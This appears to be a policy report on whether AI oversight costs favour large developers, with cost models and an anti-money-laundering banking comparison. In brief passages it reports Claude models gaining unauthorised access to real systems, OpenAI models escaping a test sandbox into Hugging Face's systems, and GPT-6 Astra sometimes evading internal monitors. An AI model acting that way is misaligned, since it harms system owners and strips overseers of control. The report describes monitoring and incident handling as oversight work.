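# Safety and monitoring capacity as a competitive advantage among AI developers

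## What oversight does an AI developer carry out?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities before release, look for customers who use them to do harm, and deal with the consequences when something goes wrong. The staff, software, data and procedures that a developer uses for this work make up its oversight capacity. Customers and governments increasingly expect developers to have this capacity. That expectation may favour companies that are already large, or smaller ones may manage to share, buy or download what they lack. Whether a safety rule is worth having is a separate question from which companies it favours.

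Most public knowledge of this work comes from frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. Two, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), publish fairly detailed accounts of their practice. Those accounts are good evidence of how the companies organise the work but weaker evidence of how effective it is.

An AI developer carries out three kinds of oversight. Model evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, mostly before release. Misuse monitoring means checking how customers use a model to find and stop harmful use. Incident handling begins when a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm. The developer works out what happened, limits the damage and may send an incident report to an authority or to other firms.

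### Testing a model

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the tests the company runs on new models. Safety evaluations check whether the model follows the company's usage policy on subjects such as self-harm, including in ambiguous requests and long conversations. Other models grade the answers, and people check the grading. The company also works with government bodies and private firms to measure "uplift" for weapons and cyber attacks, meaning how much more a person could do with the model than without it. Bias evaluations compare, for example, the model's answers to prompts written from opposing political viewpoints.

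Test results can lead a developer to change a product. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Before launch, the company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

Evaluation needs computing power, specialists and access to the model. A company can do it before it has any customers, and can hire an outside evaluator (a separate organisation that tests models or examines safety practices) for part of the job.

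### Following one suspicious account

Misuse monitoring closely resembles trust and safety, the work online platforms do to find and act on harmful content and conduct. ROOST, a non-profit that releases free safety software, divides that work into detection, investigation, review and enforcement. AI developers do all four, though not always in that order.

In May 2026, a safety classifier at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. A safety classifier is a model that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not under a written policy. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the application concerned genetic changes to the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry. Such research can help with vaccines, but it can also make a pathogen more dangerous.

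Developers carry out this first step, detection, mainly with software. Anthropic builds its classifiers out of Claude models and runs several at once, each to detect a different kind of harm. They have to process trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) without using too much computing power or blocking too many harmless requests. Some detection relies on data from other people. Anthropic compares fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports and outside notices among the company's sources.

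A single flagged request is often not enough to show whether someone is misusing a model. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that one message may look harmless when the pattern across a long conversation, or across several, is worrying. So the next step is to group related activity. Anthropic does this partly through hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. Grouping can also clear users of suspicion. When Anthropic applied this process to conversations flagged by its nuclear-weapons classifier, it found that some were ordinary discussions of the news.

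Grouping requires data above all. Sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and a developer that discards each conversation immediately has nothing to compare. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason the company began keeping 30 days of traffic with its Claude Fable 5 model. Storing conversations also requires permission. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see privileged or confidential material, and many of them found the 30-day policy hard to accept.

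A person then reviews the case. In the chikungunya case, the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, and a company that relied on software alone might have stopped there. Anthropic's staff kept investigating because the application said civilian researchers would do the work at a military research institute. They found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The investigators could not settle every question, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

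This work depends on skilled people, who are scarce. One person had to know enough virology to understand what the application proposed, and another had to know enough about online infrastructure to trace where it came from. OpenAI describes a similar division of labour for threats of violence. Trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context and decide whether to dismiss it, act on it or refer it for deeper investigation, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

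The next step is enforcement, and Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform. A developer can also take milder measures, such as warning a user or limiting access. It needs software to carry out these measures and terms of service that allow them, but no public authority, since it is only refusing to serve a customer. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, so software must make or prepare most of the decisions. The total includes people who broke other terms, such as the rule on supported countries, so it doesn't show how many users were dangerous. Over the same months, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans.

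A ban may not last, either. The operator of the platform in the chikungunya case regained access within days, and Anthropic was still banning accounts from the same cluster when it published its findings in September. The lessons a developer draws from an investigation may last longer. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists "strengthen" as a separate step, in which staff use their findings to improve classifiers and policies.

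Finally, the developer may share its findings with others. Anthropic reported its findings about the platform to the affected AI companies and to government authorities. It also receives tips. One from OpenAI led it to an account in Kenya that was mass-producing political posts disguised as spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic removed the account and built a detector for its pattern of behaviour. Such exchanges matter because, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes, people who misuse AI seldom keep to one platform and may use several companies' models at different points in an operation. To share information this way, a developer needs contacts who trust it and records it may lawfully disclose.

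The law applies most directly to reporting. US law requires online service providers to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content in the second half of 2025. ROOST notes that in 2024 more than 8 per cent of the technology industry's reports contained too little information for the clearing house to tell where the offence had happened or which police force should receive the case. Developers have more discretion over reporting threats of violence. OpenAI notifies the police when its staff judge that a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others.

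### When something goes wrong

That judgement can fail, as a case in Canada showed. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged an account for possible violent activity. The company banned the account after human review, but it saw no credible and imminent planning and did not call the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that Canadian police alleged the account's owner had killed eight people and injured about 25 in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026.

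Whether or not ChatGPT contributed to the attack, OpenAI had to respond. Its staff discovered that the same person had used a second account, which the system for catching banned users had missed, and reported it to the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referrals and would refer the first account if it came up today. She also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police. The detection software had flagged the first account eight months earlier. Afterwards, OpenAI mostly changed its threshold for referrals, the experts who help to apply it and how it communicates with police.

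An incident can also start with the model itself. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It began its own analysis and said it planned an independent review with METR, an outside evaluator. Handling a case like that takes detailed logs, engineers who can reconstruct what the model did, and managers with the authority to restrict or withdraw a product. Where the law requires an incident report, the developer also needs someone who knows what the report must contain and when it is due.

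### Where the model runs

How much oversight a company can carry out depends on its position between the model and the user. A developer that serves its own model over the internet can perform all three functions because it sees the requests, controls the accounts and can retrain the model.

A developer that releases an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so others can run and change the model. Before release, the developer can evaluate the model as thoroughly as anyone. After release, it does not see requests to other people's copies and has no accounts to group or ban. It can still investigate reported incidents and issue a warning or a corrected version, but it cannot recall copies already in circulation.

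A host is a company that runs a model, its own or another's, for customers over the internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, hosts models from many developers through its Bedrock service. Because a host sees the traffic and controls the accounts, it can monitor misuse and cut customers off. It can also test the models it offers, but it depends on the developer to alter a closed model. Hosts and customers share incident handling. Under AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS is responsible for the service itself and each customer is responsible for its own side.

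A host's oversight varies by model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with exceptions for some business customers, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. It has no such arrangement for OpenAI's open-weight models, the gpt-oss series, although Bedrock still checks images for child sexual abuse material. AWS may treat the open-weight models differently because a customer who dislikes monitoring could run them elsewhere.

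AWS does not share the stored conversations with the models' developers, so a developer whose model runs on Bedrock relies on AWS's reviewers. A developer whose model runs on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service likewise relies on Microsoft, whose authorised employees assess flagged content. The developer still has some influence over the host through the terms on which it supplies a closed model. Anthropic states that its policies for its most capable models "follow the model" onto other companies' clouds.

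These positions overlap (OpenAI serves closed models and publishes open ones), and companies can divide a single function between them. Anthropic devised an arrangement with more than 100 business customers in which the customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software searches them for signs of misuse, and the customer's staff review whatever it flags. Most of those customers already had trained security teams, but the arrangement shows that different companies can handle detection, storage and review. That matters a good deal to a small developer that hopes to buy one of these services.

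### Entrenchment or diffusion

One of two rival answers to the question about competition is entrenchment, meaning that the cost or difficulty of oversight gives firms that are already large a lasting advantage. Parts of the monitoring sequence support this answer. A developer with millions of users sees more misuse, learns from more investigations and has more information to exchange with other companies and the police. Anthropic expects AI providers to keep learning things about threats that even governments don't know, but a company with few customers will learn much less. Some of the work is also a fixed cost, which stays the same however many customers a firm serves.

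Diffusion is the spread of oversight capacity to smaller firms through sharing, purchase or free release. ROOST exists to promote it in trust and safety. The chat platform Discord donated its rules engine, Osprey. *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*, by Blaede and Bertucio, reports that Osprey runs on more than 45 million events a day at the smaller social network Bluesky. But Blaede and Bertucio also complain that most industry tools are unaffordable or inaccessible and that platforms keep rebuilding the same ones. As of May 2026, ROOST had not yet hired a full-time engineer for its development team.

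If entrenchment is the better description, we would expect small developers to leave the market, sell themselves or drop riskier products once oversight duties arrive or customers start to demand oversight, and the large firms' market share to rise and stay higher. We would also expect small firms that buy the same software to catch less misuse, because they lack the data and investigators. If diffusion is the better description, we would expect small developers to adopt shared, purchased or free tools, get roughly comparable results and keep entering the market at about the same rate as before.

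Market shares alone are not enough to decide between the two, because large AI developers also have more computing power and money and could pull ahead for reasons unrelated to safety. The timing of a change therefore matters, as does any difference between firms that face a duty and similar firms that do not. The answer may also differ from step to step, since a small company can download a classifier but not a month of traffic from millions of accounts. A small developer that gets its monitoring from a larger competitor is harder to categorize because it has the capacity, but the competitor can raise the price or withdraw the service.

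## When does the cost of oversight favour large firms?

A developer that needs oversight capacity can build it, buy it from a vendor or start from free software. The cheapest option depends largely on the developer's revenue.

### Build, buy or download

A developer that builds its own oversight pays a fixed cost, F, for a minimum team of investigators, logging software and a set of tests. It also pays a running cost that grows with use, mostly for computing power and reviewers' time. If R is its yearly revenue and m is the running cost as a share of revenue, then in-house oversight takes up this share of revenue:

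F/R + m

As revenue grows, F/R shrinks towards zero while m stays put. A vendor that charges a share v of revenue (where v is greater than m) is cheaper for any developer whose revenue is below

F/(v − m)

To illustrate the effect of size with invented numbers, suppose in-house oversight costs a fixed $12 million a year plus 1 per cent of revenue, and a vendor charges 5 per cent of revenue. A developer with $60 million in revenue would spend 21 per cent of it on in-house oversight, so it should use the vendor. A developer with $6 billion would spend 1.2 per cent in-house, less than the vendor charges. The two options cost the same at a revenue of $300 million.

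Free software reduces the small developer's costs but does not eliminate them. If the developer needs $1.5 million of staff to run the tool and act on the findings, and still has the 1 per cent running cost, it spends 3.5 per cent of revenue. That is cheaper than buying from the vendor, but nearly three times the large developer's share.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | $60 million developer, in-house | $6 billion developer, in-house | Vendor is cheaper below |
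|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.2% | $300 million |
| Fixed cost of $3 million, not $12 million | 6% | 1.05% | $75 million |
| Running cost of 3%, not 1% | 23% | 3.2% | $600 million |
| Vendor charges 2%, not 5% | 21% | 1.2% | $1.2 billion |

The gap between the two developers comes from the fixed cost. Cutting that cost by three quarters shrinks the gap from almost 20 percentage points to about 5. Tripling the running cost doesn't change the gap, because both developers pay the same two extra percentage points. An expensive safeguard therefore doesn't necessarily favour large firms. If every firm needs the same minimum team, even a fairly cheap safeguard can hurt a very small firm.

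The vendor's price depends on competition. A vendor with the same costs as in the example could serve fifty customers, each with $60 million in revenue, for 1.4 per cent of their combined revenue. If it can charge 5 per cent, either it has few competitors or each customer needs a lot of separate work.

### What safeguards cost to run

Published figures for the cost of oversight vary widely. They mostly cover computing power rather than staff, so they are a better guide to running costs than to fixed costs.

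Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have become much cheaper to run. The first generation raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, and the version the company described in January 2026 adds about 1 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains the saving. A probe checks every exchange for signs of harm by running a very small calculation on the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers from which it works out each token. The probe needs almost no extra computing because the model already produces these numbers as it writes an answer. In a month-long trial, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of real traffic to a second classifier that needs more computing.

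A similar two-stage system without a probe cost about eight times as much. Only a company that runs the model itself can read the activations, so a small firm that builds its product on someone else's closed model can't use a probe of its own. It needs a separate filter, and Anthropic estimated in 2025 that using one of its small models to screen a larger one added roughly 25 per cent to the cost of serving the larger model. A small firm that hosts an open-weight model can read the activations. The general design is not a trade secret either. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the practice of running a less expensive screen first to 2001 work on object detection.

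OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports higher figures, with up to 16 per cent of total computing power going to safety reasoning in some launches. In safety reasoning, a model works through a written policy before it labels a piece of content. OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and more checking, then adjusts as it learns about the risks.

The most recent large figure is for the cost of monitoring the models themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts code and AI models. OpenAI then introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026), and OpenAI says it won't bill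 customers for it. By September, OpenAI was also monitoring all outside use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involved tools, at "significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

To compare these figures with the formula, we must convert a share of computing cost into a share of revenue. *“AI安全”的市场意义*, an article by Zhao Ying (赵颖) on the market effects of AI safety, cites a Barclays estimate that some leading developers have a gross margin above 80 per cent on serving models. At that margin, computing takes less than 20 per cent of the revenue from serving models, so a 20 per cent overhead on computing takes less than 4 per cent. A developer that spends half its revenue on computing would lose 10 per cent to the same overhead. A running cost can therefore also favour large firms, if they have better margins.

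Barclays also estimated that if the industry adopted OpenAI's 20 per cent, monitoring would cost about $44 billion in 2027, adding 18 per cent to basic computing costs of $246 billion. Of the computing that developers would have to monitor, $104 billion is for the later stages of training and $114 billion is for serving models. The cost of monitoring customers' use grows with sales, but a newcomer has to pay for monitoring during training before it has sold anything, so nearly half of the bill behaves like a fixed cost.

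eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that the overhead will raise the barrier to entry for frontier models. It probably will, but only by adding up to a fifth to training bills that already keep most companies out. A developer of weaker models may avoid it altogether, since OpenAI applies the requirement only to models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol.

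Incidents add costs that are hard to budget for. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites expert estimates that the Hugging Face investigation cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million in computing power alone. That would be 7 to 25 per cent of the example developer's $60 million yearly revenue, though a small developer would usually have less activity to reconstruct.

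In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tries to make such spending visible. The company estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development computing from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week at one company is limited evidence, and the total may include research that has little to do with monitoring customers or testing products.

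Basic classification software is cheap. OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists the smaller of OpenAI's free safety models at $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million tokens written. If each check involves reading 2,000 tokens, including the written policy, and writing 200, a million checks cost about $210. A small developer that runs several million checks a month would spend far more on employing one person to investigate the results.

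### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, the quality of oversight doesn't depend on who provides it. In practice, a large developer may get better oversight for the same money because it has more data. Suppose one conversation in a million involves a particular kind of dangerous request. A service with 100,000 conversations a day will get about one every ten days, while a service with a billion will get about a thousand a day, so its developer can learn to recognise them much faster.

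Some evidence suggests that the need for labelled data can favour large developers. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy without such training. A large developer can collect and label examples from its own traffic.

But developers can also make training data. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on examples that a model generated from written rules about what to allow. They used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to set the sensitivity of several classifiers. They trained the probe on only about a quarter of their training examples, because more did not improve it. However, they needed real traffic to measure how often the finished system refused requests in practice, and they suggest that more realistic data could improve future versions.

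The data advantage is therefore probably modest for judging a single exchange, where a small developer can start from generated examples. It is probably larger for finding an operation spread over many accounts, because nobody can generate a realistic record of how such accounts behave without having seen real ones. Testing is a separate obstacle for small developers. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break Anthropic's system, in about 198,000 attempts, and a small developer would need about the same effort to get the same assurance.

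Size has drawbacks too. A famous developer with a very capable model is likely to attract more people who want to misuse it, which raises its running costs. Reviewing flagged requests also gets harder as volume grows. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. At that rate, a service with 100,000 requests a day would have 50 to review, which one person could read, while a service with a billion would have 500,000. A small developer may lose this advantage if strict oversight at larger companies drives abusers towards it.

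Finally, a developer that buys monitoring may still be legally responsible when the monitoring fails, in which case it needs its own staff to check the vendor's work. If the $60 million developer pays the vendor 5 per cent of its revenue and spends another $1.5 million on its own staff, its cost rises to 7.5 per cent of revenue, and the revenue above which building is cheaper than buying falls from $300 million to about $260 million. A $10 million fine for a missed case would also take 17 per cent of this developer's yearly revenue, against less than 0.2 per cent for the $6 billion developer.

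### How a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money

A large firm might welcome a costly rule if the rule costs its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive competitors out and then raises its prices. Predatory pricing is expensive, and the reward is uncertain. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't need large cash reserves and can profit immediately, even if all its rivals stay in business. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

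Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms. Each small firm accepts the market price and produces until one more unit would cost more than it would sell for. When a rule raises the cost of that extra unit, the small firms produce less. That leaves more demand for the dominant firm, so it can sell its original output at a higher price. Its profit rises if the price increases by more than its own average cost does.

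Suppose a rule adds $4 to the small firms' cost of producing each extra unit and $1 to the dominant firm's average cost. If the price rises by $2, the dominant firm earns $1 more on each unit. But if all customers would leave at any higher price, the price can't rise, and the dominant firm earns $1 less on each unit.

In that model, the rule has to raise the cost of producing an extra unit, as a classifier that checks every request would. A fixed cost, such as having to employ five investigators, gives a developer no direct reason to change what it charges for one more request, but it may lead the developer to close.

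Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*, showed that a firm can gain from this kind of rule even if its own fixed cost rises as much as everyone else's. In a hypothetical market, a single firm would make $36 million a year before fixed costs, two firms would make $16 million each and three would make $9 million each. With a fixed cost of $10 million, two firms make a profit of $6 million each, and a third would lose money. If a rule raises the fixed cost to $16 million, two firms can no longer make a profit, so one leaves. The survivor pays $6 million more in fixed costs, but its profit rises from $6 million to $20 million.

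Let π(n) be each firm's profit before fixed costs when there are n firms. Another firm would have entered if it could do so profitably, so the fixed cost is at least π(n+1), and each existing firm's net profit is at most π(n) − π(n+1). If the fixed cost rises to π(n), just enough to make one firm leave, each survivor earns π(n−1) − π(n). In most standard models of competition, each additional competitor reduces profit per firm by less than the one before it, so the survivors earn more than they did before the fixed cost rose.

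A firm gains from a higher fixed cost only if a rival leaves the market. If every firm stays, all of them are worse off. In Hviid and Olczak's basic model, the firms start out identical, and one firm signals that it intends to stay by raising the cost. Among AI developers, it is easier to guess which would leave, because the same fixed cost takes up a much larger share of a small developer's revenue. Even then, a large developer gains little if the company that leaves served different customers.

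Being able to buy monitoring from a vendor or use a free tool limits both effects, because a rule can't raise a small developer's cost much above the price of that substitute. This protection is weaker if the vendor is also the dominant firm. Salop and Scheffman discuss companies that take over a supplier and then charge rivals more for something they need, and a large developer that sold monitoring to smaller ones could also raise its price. The fact that a company benefits from a safety rule doesn't show that it asked for the rule.

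### Will AI make compliance cheap?

If AI can do most of the work of oversight, the fixed cost may fall so far that a firm's size hardly matters. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) make a careful version of this argument in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. They say they generally lean opposite ways on regulating AI, but they agree that AI systems will take over many of the tasks that regulation requires. These include attacking a model to find its weaknesses, running standard safety tests, watching for incidents, filing reports and keeping up with changes in the law.

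They propose to write this expectation into legislation with an "automatability trigger", which delays a rule until software can do most of the work. Their example is a law on exporting powerful models that could help someone engineer a pathogen. Human experts now do much of the testing for that ability, which a large firm can afford but a small one may not be able to. The law would take effect only after an official found that an automated test was available to every affected firm on fair terms, had false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 per cent each, and cost no more than $10,000 per model. For the $60 million developer, that is less than 0.02 per cent of yearly revenue.

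Many existing AI laws try to protect small firms by exempting them. A trigger that delays a law until compliance can be automated would also limit the cost for the firms the law covers. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the risk that a dangerous ability could arrive before the automated test for it, in which case the law would take effect too late.

They also accept that some tasks will stay expensive. Software can't guard a building, replace people where a rule requires human testers, or shorten a six-month waiting period. They describe their claim that AI will reduce compliance costs in some cases as "fairly modest."

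O'Keefe and Frazier predict that the cost of meeting a constant level of regulation will fall. Experience with safeguards supports this prediction, as the cost of Anthropic's weapons classifiers fell by more than 90 per cent in one generation. Within months, however, OpenAI had added a new kind of monitoring with a 20 per cent overhead. If more capable models lead companies or governments to demand more oversight, the total cost can rise even as each check gets cheaper.

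Automated monitors also need updating as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. A frontier developer therefore has to keep paying researchers to improve the monitors. A small developer with a less capable model may be able to use older monitors for longer.

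Investigation is harder to automate than detection. In the biology and violence cases described earlier, staff had to interpret ambiguous evidence and decide whether to tell the authorities. AI will no doubt speed up this work, but someone at the company must still be accountable for the decision. For a small developer, employing that person may be a large part of the fixed cost of oversight.

The companies that make the best AI also tend to get the best automation first. OpenAI developed its Safety Reasoner for internal use before it released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight version of the same approach. The released version was nearly as good in tests. The internal system was only marginally better on one public set of test questions, and there was no statistically significant difference on an older set.

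Later tools may not spread so easily. OpenAI tested Astra with its latest in-house automated attackers, and a small developer may not be able to buy equivalent ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, summarises an Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models are safe to release. Some of the debate inside the companies is over whether to keep future models for internal use only. If they do, they could automate their own oversight with models that nobody else can use.

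O'Keefe and Frazier suggest giving firms that build compliance tools early access to restricted models. They also want regulators to approve automated tools only when several vendors offer them, because a few dominant vendors could keep the savings for themselves. Both ideas would help smaller developers more than a general fall in the cost of AI would.

### Four tests

Four questions help to predict whether a particular oversight duty will favour large firms.

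1. Is the cost fixed? A duty to employ a qualified investigator weighs most on small firms. A duty to run a classifier on every request costs each firm roughly in proportion to its traffic, although firms with thin margins will feel it more.
2. Can a firm buy or share the capacity? The price matters as much as the existence of a seller, and so does the number of sellers. A tool that needs access to a model's activations is no use to a firm that can't get it.
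3. Does scale improve it? If a firm with more users catches more abuse for the same money, then a small firm with identical software will still offer weaker protection. If generated or public data works almost as well, it won't.
4. Who stays liable? A small developer gains most from a vendor when the law lets it rely on the vendor's work. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that proper use of an approved tool could count as evidence of compliance, or even protect a firm from negligence claims, as long as the firm had not misled the tool or manipulated its results. Without some protection of this kind, the developer pays the vendor and still has to plan for the vendor's mistakes.

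## Did anti-money-laundering rules move business to large banks?

Anti-money-laundering rules have required US banks to help the government trace criminal money since 1970. The rules apply to thousands of banks of very different sizes, and economists have data from before and after the government began to enforce them more strictly. This makes banking a good place to look for evidence that such rules entrench large firms.

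### What a bank must do

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look legal. Under US anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, a bank must verify who its customers are, judge how risky each one is and watch accounts for unusual activity. If a suspicious transaction involves $5,000 or more, the bank must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. It must also report cash transactions above $10,000, search its records about every two weeks for names that FinCEN supplies, train its staff, appoint an officer to run its AML programme and arrange independent tests of the programme.

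Much anti-money-laundering work closely resembles misuse monitoring by AI developers. Software or a cashier notices something odd, an investigator looks at the customer's other activity, and someone decides whether to report it. Most alerts lead to no further action, as in AI. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a community bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine reports. But banks have less choice than AI developers about whether to do this work. Federal examiners generally check each bank's programme every 12 to 18 months.

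The rules may soon become lighter. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed rewriting the requirements for AML programmes, partly to reduce the burden on banks. Small banks could use simpler risk assessments under the proposal, according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*. In November FinCEN also proposed changes to the customer checks, as the FDIC (2026), a federal bank regulator, announced. All the evidence on costs and competition comes from the older rules.

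### What the work costs

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that 11 banks and credit unions each spent between about $14,000 and about $21 million on anti-money-laundering work in 2018. This spending was about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the three smallest institutions and about 0.6 per cent at the three largest. A sample of 11 can't represent the whole industry. GAO left fines out of its estimates and did not judge how well each institution did the work.

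Large banks' costs per customer were not consistently lower. The largest bank spent $44 on checks for each new account, the most in the sample, while the two smallest spent $7 and $8. A cash report cost between $3 and $12, with no clear link to bank size.

Small banks did worse on tasks that don't shrink with the number of customers. One small credit union searched its records by hand for the names FinCEN supplied. Each of that year's 28 lists took about eight hours, and the searches accounted for nearly a third of the credit union's AML costs. The other ten institutions used software, and most needed an hour or less per list. A small bank can also happen to get time-consuming cases. One filed only two reports, both about possible fraud involving older customers, and each took about 80 hours.

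Small banks could buy some of the compliance capacity they lacked. All but the two largest banks hired an outside auditor to test their programmes, for about $14,000 on average. The two largest used their own audit teams, at about $400,000 and $600,000 a year. One small community bank paid about $7,200 a year for software that flagged transactions under fixed rules, while a bank with more than $1 billion in assets paid about $33,000 for software that also used each customer's history.

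Such prices help explain why the gap in GAO's sample is only about 1.4 percentage points. The gap between a small and a large AI developer was almost 20 points in the earlier invented example of fixed costs. A bank's programme also has to match its risks, so a credit union with a handful of staff and few risky customers can meet the rules for about $15,000 a year.

Spending understates the burden because banks also turn business away. All but the largest bank told GAO they avoided some products, customers or places to limit AML costs. At least six refused accounts to money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters. One small bank decided against opening a branch near a college campus because it worried about the cost of monitoring the many international students there.

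Two larger surveys also found that small banks pay proportionately more, but they cover all bank regulation, not just AML. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016) found that compliance took 8.7 per cent of non-interest expenses in 2014 at banks with less than $100 million in assets, and 2.9 per cent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. More than 60 per cent of the money went on staff. In an analysis of the 469 banks, confidential ratings by bank supervisors gave no sign that the larger ones spent less because they did the work badly. The analysis also warned that small banks might have a reason to exaggerate their costs.

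*Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) uses data for 2015 to 2024 from an annual survey of community banks by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, an association of state regulators. Compliance accounted for 11 to 15.5 per cent of staff costs in the smallest quarter of banks, depending on the year, and 5.6 to 9.6 per cent in the largest quarter. The gap was widest in consulting, where compliance accounted for about 50 to 64 per cent of costs at the smallest banks and 19 to 30 per cent at the largest (Siems and Ross, *Too Small to Scale*). The banks estimated these shares themselves, and only about one in ten US banks took part.

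The smallest banks in GAO's sample spent about 2 per cent of operating expenses on AML. That is probably less than half of a small bank's compliance costs, although the samples are too different to give an exact share. The surveys alone therefore can't establish that AML rules favour large banks. *The USA Patriot Act's differential impact on large and small banks* (Dolar and Shughart, 2012) provides better evidence. It examines California counties that the government considered at high risk of money laundering, before and after the Patriot Act of 2001 expanded banks' duties, and concludes that the costs fell disproportionately on smaller institutions.

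### What happened after 2012

A small bank may pay proportionately more for compliance and still keep its customers. *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) examined whether business moved to large banks.

The study focused on a change in the enforcement of anti-money-laundering (AML) rules. In late 2012, HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over money laundering charges, and First Bank of Delaware lost its charter because of AML failures. FinCEN set up a separate enforcement division that year, and regulators began requiring firms to admit wrongdoing when they settled cases. Large banks responded by hiring more compliance staff, with JPMorgan adding 4,000 and HSBC 3,000.

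Stricter enforcement applied nationwide, so a simple comparison of banks before and after 2012 would mix its effects with those of other changes at the time. Ağca and her co-authors instead compared places where stricter enforcement should have mattered more with places where it should have mattered less. They used the counties that the White House drug policy office designates as High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas. In 2012 these made up about 17 per cent of counties and had 53 per cent of bank branches, but 74 per cent of suspicious activity reports came from them. Banks in these counties have more anti-money-laundering work.

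The method first compares changes in branch numbers between exposed counties and other counties, then compares the results for large and small banks. Suppose small banks went from 100 branches to 95 in exposed counties and from 100 to 98 elsewhere. The estimated effect of enforcement on small banks would be a loss of three branches. If large banks gained two branches in exposed counties and one elsewhere, the estimated effect on them would be a gain of one, and the gap between large and small banks would be four branches. A nationwide trend, such as the spread of online banking, cancels out if it affects both kinds of county equally.

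The main part of their model is:

y = β₁(After × Exposed) + β₂(After × Large) + β₃(After × Exposed × Large) + other terms

Here y measures the branches or deposits of one bank in one county in one year, from 2010 to 2016, and "after" means from 2013 onwards. The coefficient β₁ is the change for small banks in exposed counties relative to other counties, and β₃ is the extra change for large banks, so the net change for large banks is β₁ + β₃. The other terms remove lasting differences between banks and between counties. In the strictest version, they also remove anything that affected a whole bank or a whole county in a particular year, so only β₃, the gap between large and small banks, can be estimated.

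A bank counts as large here if it is in the top 1 per cent by deposits and has at least 100 branches. All other banks count as small, including many that customers would think of as big.

| Change after 2012, exposed counties relative to others | Branches | Deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Small banks (β₁) | −0.028 | −0.392 |
| Extra change for large banks (β₃) | +0.035 | +0.676 |
| Net change for large banks (β₁ + β₃) | +0.007 | +0.284 |
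| Gap between large and small, strictest version | +0.033 | +0.331 |
| The same gap, using only similar counties | +0.023 (not statistically significant) | +0.211 |

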